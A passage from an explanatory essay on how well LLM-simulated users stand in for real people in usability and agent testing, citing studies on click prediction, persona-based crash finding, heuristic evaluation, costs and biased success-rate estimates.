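Simulated users are also less varied than people. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) repeated 12 studies in which 3,431 people had looked at a picture of an interface and chosen where to click first. When GPT-4.1 was asked to predict the whole group's clicks, its most popular choice matched people's in 71 percent of tasks, but its overall pattern of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53 percent. People chose an average of nine different elements per task, while GPT-4.1 chose about five.

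Simulating the participants one at a time made this much worse. The personas differed in age, personality and experience, but nearly all of them clicked the same thing. Together they chose an average of 1.16 different elements per task. Using the newer GPT-5.2 to predict the group's clicks added a little variety, but the predictions weren't significantly closer to people's actual clicks.

Kuric and colleagues are connected to UXtweak, a company that has a user research platform and an interest in studies with real participants. Their tests of two models can't support their conclusion that no future model of this kind can be trusted. But the lack of variety is consistent with the medical trial, where simulated patients were usually either all correct or all wrong.

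### Finding faults and estimating success rates

To find a fault, it is enough for one user to run into it, and the developer can then confirm it. It doesn't matter if that user was unrealistic. If a problem affects a share q of users, the chance that at least one of n independent users reveals it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Even when simulated users don't need to be realistic, variety among them matters. If a problem affects 10 percent of people, a test with 20 varied users has an 88 percent chance of revealing it. If 20 simulated users all behave alike, the chance is about 10 percent, the same as with one user.

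*Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (2026) gives evidence that personas can provide some of this variety. Agents given personas with different testing habits each triggered 29 to 38 crashes in phone apps, while an agent without a persona triggered 22. These crashes are real failures even though simulated users triggered them. Nine different personas together also found substantially more distinct bugs than nine runs without a persona.

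A model can also inspect an app as an expert would, without imitating a user. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a model that checked two apps against usability principles found 73 and 77 percent of the known problems, while five human experts together found 57 and 63 percent.

Simulation is also useful where recruiting people would be slow or harmful. *SusBench* (2025) notes that it may be unethical to test people on manipulative designs that exploit vulnerable users. Simulation is often cheap, too. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), generating a new set of customer-service tasks cost $725, and evaluating six agents on it with two simulated customers cost $520.

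Estimating a success rate is different, because the simulated users have to succeed and fail about as often as real ones. Adding more simulated users doesn't correct a bias. In a thousand conversations with the easiest simulated customer in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent's measured success rate would be about 78 percent, with a margin of error of less than 3 points. The rate with people, 63.6 percent, is far outside that range.

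Simulation can also reproduce the direction of an effect without getting its size right. *AgentA/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) had 1,000 simulated shoppers use two versions of Amazon's search filters. A shorter list of filters led to more purchases, as it had in a parallel experiment with people. This is encouraging, but a single comparison has a good chance of matching in direction by luck.

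Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order. Such a check can be affordable. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, not counting recruitment fees or the doctors' time.
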